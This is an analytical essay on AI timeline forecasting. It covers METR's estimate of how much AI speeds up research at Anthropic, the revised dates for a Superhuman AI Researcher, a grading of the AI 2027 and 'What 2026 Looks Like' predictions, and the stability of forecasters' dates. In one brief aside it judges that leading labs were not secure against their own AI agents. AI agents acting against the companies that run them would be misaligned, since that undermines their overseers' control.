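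The next table shows how the speedup from AI depends on both disputed numbers. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The top row is close to what Greenblatt had expected before the assessment. It also agrees with Kwa's estimate from code output, which implied an overall acceleration of 1.33 in the spring. If the gain from AI then doubled in five months, researcher uplift would have reached 4 by October, and the same formulas would give an overall acceleration of about 1.6. So an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 is believable, but the other evidence fits a somewhat lower number at least as well.

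### From 1.7 to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as implying an AI-driven acceleration by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been under 4% even in their boldest model, Kokotajlo's. They responded with several new forecasts of when a company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
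|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

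The update reports that all of its authors now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's report or Anthropic's own measurements, and an error in those would affect several rows at once. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can drive an explosion, and the compute objection is a challenge to that assumption. The method that extends staff reports gives the latest date, even though staff reports probably exaggerate.

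The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the full model, and it is also the hardest to defend. The forecasters discarded the simulated histories that didn't match an acceleration of 1.7 and looked at when the SAR arrived in the rest. This would be sound if they knew the acceleration to be 1.7. But suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a number if the true figure was 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it was lower. Starting from Kokotajlo's 4%, the probability that the true figure is that high rises only to

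(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

The forecasters suspect that something in their model was wrong, so the 4% may itself have been a mistake. They examined several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. If the model was wrong, its few remaining runs are a poor guide to what happens next.

In the typical one of those runs, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which can be compared with other evidence. P-Zero Research's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 roughly matches human experts at choosing between research options, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. When METR asked AI to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates, because its AI was then improving more slowly.

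Lifland and colleagues admit that they published in a hurry because the topic is urgent, and that their modeling may contain errors. They think it very unlikely that any error would change the main conclusions. That judgment calls for caution, because two outside readers cut their first model's probability for 2027 almost in half within months.

METR studied only Anthropic, but this is a smaller problem than it seems because Anthropic is among the companies most likely to build the first SAR. Whether benchmark progress carries over to research ability matters a great deal, though, because METR's evidence is strongest for well-specified tasks, which AI was already best at. The extrapolation of research taste is therefore the most useful row in the table. It assumes no further acceleration, so it can be wrong only if the recent pace doesn't last or if benchmark progress doesn't carry over to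 research taste.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The scores of Anthropic's next internal models could soon show whether AI's boost to AI research is compounding. If it is, the scores should rise above the line that METR fitted from October 2025 to October 2026. If they stay on that line, the boost is large and lasting but isn't yet growing.

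## How earlier forecasts have turned out

The scores of Anthropic's next models will be one test of the forecasts for 2027, but many earlier predictions about AI were for dates that have already passed.

### A story written in 2021

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote it one year at a time, asking at each step what would plausibly come next, and he and his co-authors later used the same method for *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) reviewed how its predictions had turned out with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

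In the story, AI companies earn enough by 2023 to recoup their training costs within about a year. By 2025, bigger models are no longer exciting. Companies let their models run for longer before answering and combine them into teams that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". The models also write notes to themselves as they work. Reasoning models and agents now work much like this. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

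Kokotajlo got other events right but misdated them. Astral Codex Ten points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 rather than 2025. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. His biggest miss was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He now says he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the real effect of AI propaganda is very hard to measure.

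*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as we should expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. Technical predictions were correct more often than social ones, and the story's predictions of AI capabilities tended to be too low.

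These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as "the hype is building" for 2022. The grader marked as wrong the prediction that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, but a reader replied that it had seemed exactly right.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. With half credit for partial hits, it scores 57%, while Kokotajlo scores 67% even though he predicted up to three years ahead. But either could have scored higher by predicting easier things, so the comparison shows only that Kokotajlo did well for someone describing a whole world in detail.

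### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* grades its story by pace, comparing how long the story took to reach a given level with how long the real world took. For example, the leading company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six or seven months, so real progress on this measure was a little under half as fast as in the story.

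Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

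Their overall figure of 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace and which they considered less central. That choice is reasonable, and it made their own forecast look worse.

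The result for time horizons depends even more on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website.

Outsiders disagreed about SWE-bench for similar reasons. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) noted that a model had scored 82% by the end of September and concluded that the scenario was about a month ahead of reality. The model got that score by making many attempts in parallel. A commenter calculated that, even with that score included, scores had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three, and by only 1.8 points in total over the latest four months. At that rate, reaching 85% would take almost seven more months.

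In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90%. They also stopped counting two sets of predictions: the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been one of the worst misses, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from faster progress.

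The most important measure in the scenario is uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts (2026), a newsletter, objected that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo replied that it had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point, because the team now thought it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Lifland described the 17% as the amount by which progress was slower than predicted. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, and the team can't observe uplift directly.

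By November, this measure had gone from one of the worst to one of the best. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's study of Anthropic as showing an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. But time horizons now look far behind the scenario. In February, the team expected a typical *AI 2027* path to reach a time horizon of about 120 hours (three work weeks) at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's November result of 27 hours at 50% success implies about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. At the recent growth rate, that is 15 to 17 months behind, although METR's switch to harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

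### From a pace to a date

The team uses the pace of actual progress to revise the dates in AI 2027. In the scenario, takeoff lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February, the team moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. In August, it calculated that a 75% pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that a 60% pace would mean early 2028.

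The story was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 100% can still be as fast as they expected, or faster. A superhuman coder arrives 23 months into the story, while Lifland's median for it at the time was 2030, which corresponds to a pace of less than 40%. Every published estimate of the overall pace is well above that.

But this conversion assumes that the pace stays the same, and it may not, because the story's later events depend on AI speeding up research. Real events could get ahead of the story after years of being behind if AI speeds up research more than predicted, while takeoff might never happen if the speedup is small.

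### What the story missed

In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026 and makes acquiring compute a priority. Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this by August, though they say they aren't experts on China. The forecast for the technology was closer. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months.

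They said their biggest error was their forecast of public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter reasonably objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserves more trust than the forecasters' impression. However, public attention has little effect on how quickly AI improves, so including it in the average probably makes the pace a worse guide to timing.

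They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the level of security in the story, because the companies weren't secure against their own AI agents.

### Grades from outside

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the measures, estimated some of the values themselves and decided how to average them. They published their spreadsheet and often graded themselves harshly, but independent grades would be better evidence.

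The most systematic outside effort is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to *AI 2027*'s authors. In April 2026, it listed 53 predictions, of which 27 (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Excluding those 22 raises the success rate to 87%. The tracker isn't fully independent, because it uses the *AI 2027* authors' own grades as a reference point.

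According to the tracker, most capabilities arrived later than in the scenario, but many risks arrived earlier. For example, in the scenario, the ability to find serious security flaws becomes a concern with Agent-2 in early 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws about a year before that.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also gives a favorable assessment. FutureSearch had some stake in the result because it contributed to the original timelines forecast, but it also had a reason to be skeptical because its estimates were the most cautious. The update notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, much as the company in the scenario keeps Agent-2 to itself.

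Some of FutureSearch's other matches are loose. In the story, the government sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers" at the leading company. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. In both cases, a government treats caution about AI as disloyalty, but a reader looking for similarities could match many other events to the passage. FutureSearch says it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

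### Trends extended too cautiously

Extrapolations have more often been too slow. Cotra's biological anchors report greatly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. METR's original trend was also too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and three doublings at seven months each would have raised that to about eight hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, which the old trend would have reached about a year later. The tasks changed in the meantime, so the size of the error is uncertain.

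Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to grade because it combines an extrapolation with claims about politics and security. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two still open and two too early to judge.

### Forecasts from judgment

Pooled forecasts have also had large errors. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. AI Futures Project quotes Lifland as saying that he and the crowd "badly underestimated progress". The results helped move his median forecast for the arrival of AGI from 2060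 to 2050.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on subjects such as elections and wars, gave this a 2.3% chance on average, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a good record on other subjects evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, whose median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. Like many of the panel's forecasts, this one cannot be tested for years.

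AI researchers' expectations have been unstable. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but researchers who understood well where the field was going would have revised their forecasts less.

By 2025, forecasters had gone from underestimating progress on benchmarks to overestimating it. Participants in one survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of that year to be 88%, but it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had made both mistakes. She was surprised to have been too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue, since people usually expect the reverse. In early 2026, she made the forecast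 of time horizons that she soon judged much too conservative.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the 2025 results. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing. A wrong benchmark forecast gives these people little reason to change when they expect human-level AI.

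### The dates keep moving

*AI 2027* has unusually good records of how its forecasters changed their minds. The table shows their median dates for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project, which reported in April that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
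| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The later dates given in the winter of 2025–26 followed the team's new model of December 2025 and slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario had described. Marcus treated the change as vindication, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That overstated their agreement, since Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means he thought AGI was about as likely as not to arrive by then.

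In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier because time horizons were growing faster and new coding agents were proving useful. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues reported that by August these medians were November 2027 and January 2030. In November, the whole team concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

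The latest dates aren't fully comparable with the older ones. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically possible, without a deliberate slowdown. Before then, only some of the forecasters assumed this. The milestones also differ, because a Superhuman AI Researcher must do more than an Automated Coder.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In April, FutureSearch moved its date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of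 its progress in mathematics.

According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, forecast dates across the field became much earlier, and in the second half of the year they became even later than they had been before those models. Wiblin admits that opinion was already reversing again by the time he published.

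### Responsive or unstable?

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so moving a date isn't a fault in itself. But nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster will move next. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 but thinks new evidence will probably raise that figure. If they see a 75% chance that they will soon say 60% and a 25% chance that they will say 20%, their average future forecast is 50%, so they should say 50% now.

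This rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can move later even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to December 2030, mostly within six months, which is too fast for this effect to explain.

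Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates have tended to move in the same direction several times in a row. If the two forecasters were overreacting to each piece of news, their dates would often move one way and then back again. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in 2026. He reversed direction at two of ten opportunities. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer reversals would have been about 5%. Lifland reversed direction at two of nine opportunities, for which the chance is 9%.

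This suggests that, if anything, both forecasters should have made larger changes sooner. The evidence is weak, because they have changed their forecasts only a few times and they influence each other. Their reasons for the changes may also be poor. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Those people may know something useful, but they may also just be repeating one another.

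The size of the revisions is easier to defend. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Moving the median by two or three years is a small adjustment for someone that uncertain, though it will look like a contradiction to readers who remember only the median.

### What a good record can prove

A good track record earns a forecaster more trust, but mainly on similar questions. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 story should count in favor of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He noted that the earlier story had covered the steps from text predictors to chatbots, reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* covers a shorter time but more technological change, including new architectures and an intelligence explosion.

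Kokotajlo's 2021 story gets attention partly because it proved accurate. If many people had written such stories, one of them might have been this accurate by luck. Few people did, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *AI 2027* is still a fairer test, because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

We also need to know what other well-informed people expected. Thane (2025) suggests that *AI 2027* reflects the default view among a fairly broad group of people who follow AI, and asks whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found "What 2026 Looks Like" equally unsurprising. If so, Kokotajlo's success is stronger evidence that this group understood AI well than that he has special skill.

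The outcome of a prediction supports one view over another only where the two views disagree. One skeptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected events to roughly follow the scenario until the start of 2027, and disagreed only about what happens when Agent-2 arrives. Suppose the events of 2025 and 2026 were 60% likely if the scenario's view of AI is right and 50% likely if the skeptic's is. Someone who began with even odds should now give the scenario's view about a 55% chance. Second Thoughts similarly argues that forecasts of explosive and gradual change don't diverge much until very capable AI arrives. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but agrees that it will take care to interpret.

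The 53 predictions in the tracker are a much weaker test than 53 predictions about unrelated subjects would be, because their outcomes are linked. If investment in AI had collapsed in 2025, the predictions about compute, revenue, valuations and benchmarks would probably all have failed.

AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so its arrival date can't show whether anyone's probabilities for it were well calibrated. The date can still help us choose between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 20%. If it arrives that year, the evidence favors the first forecaster by three to one, and if it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by two to one.
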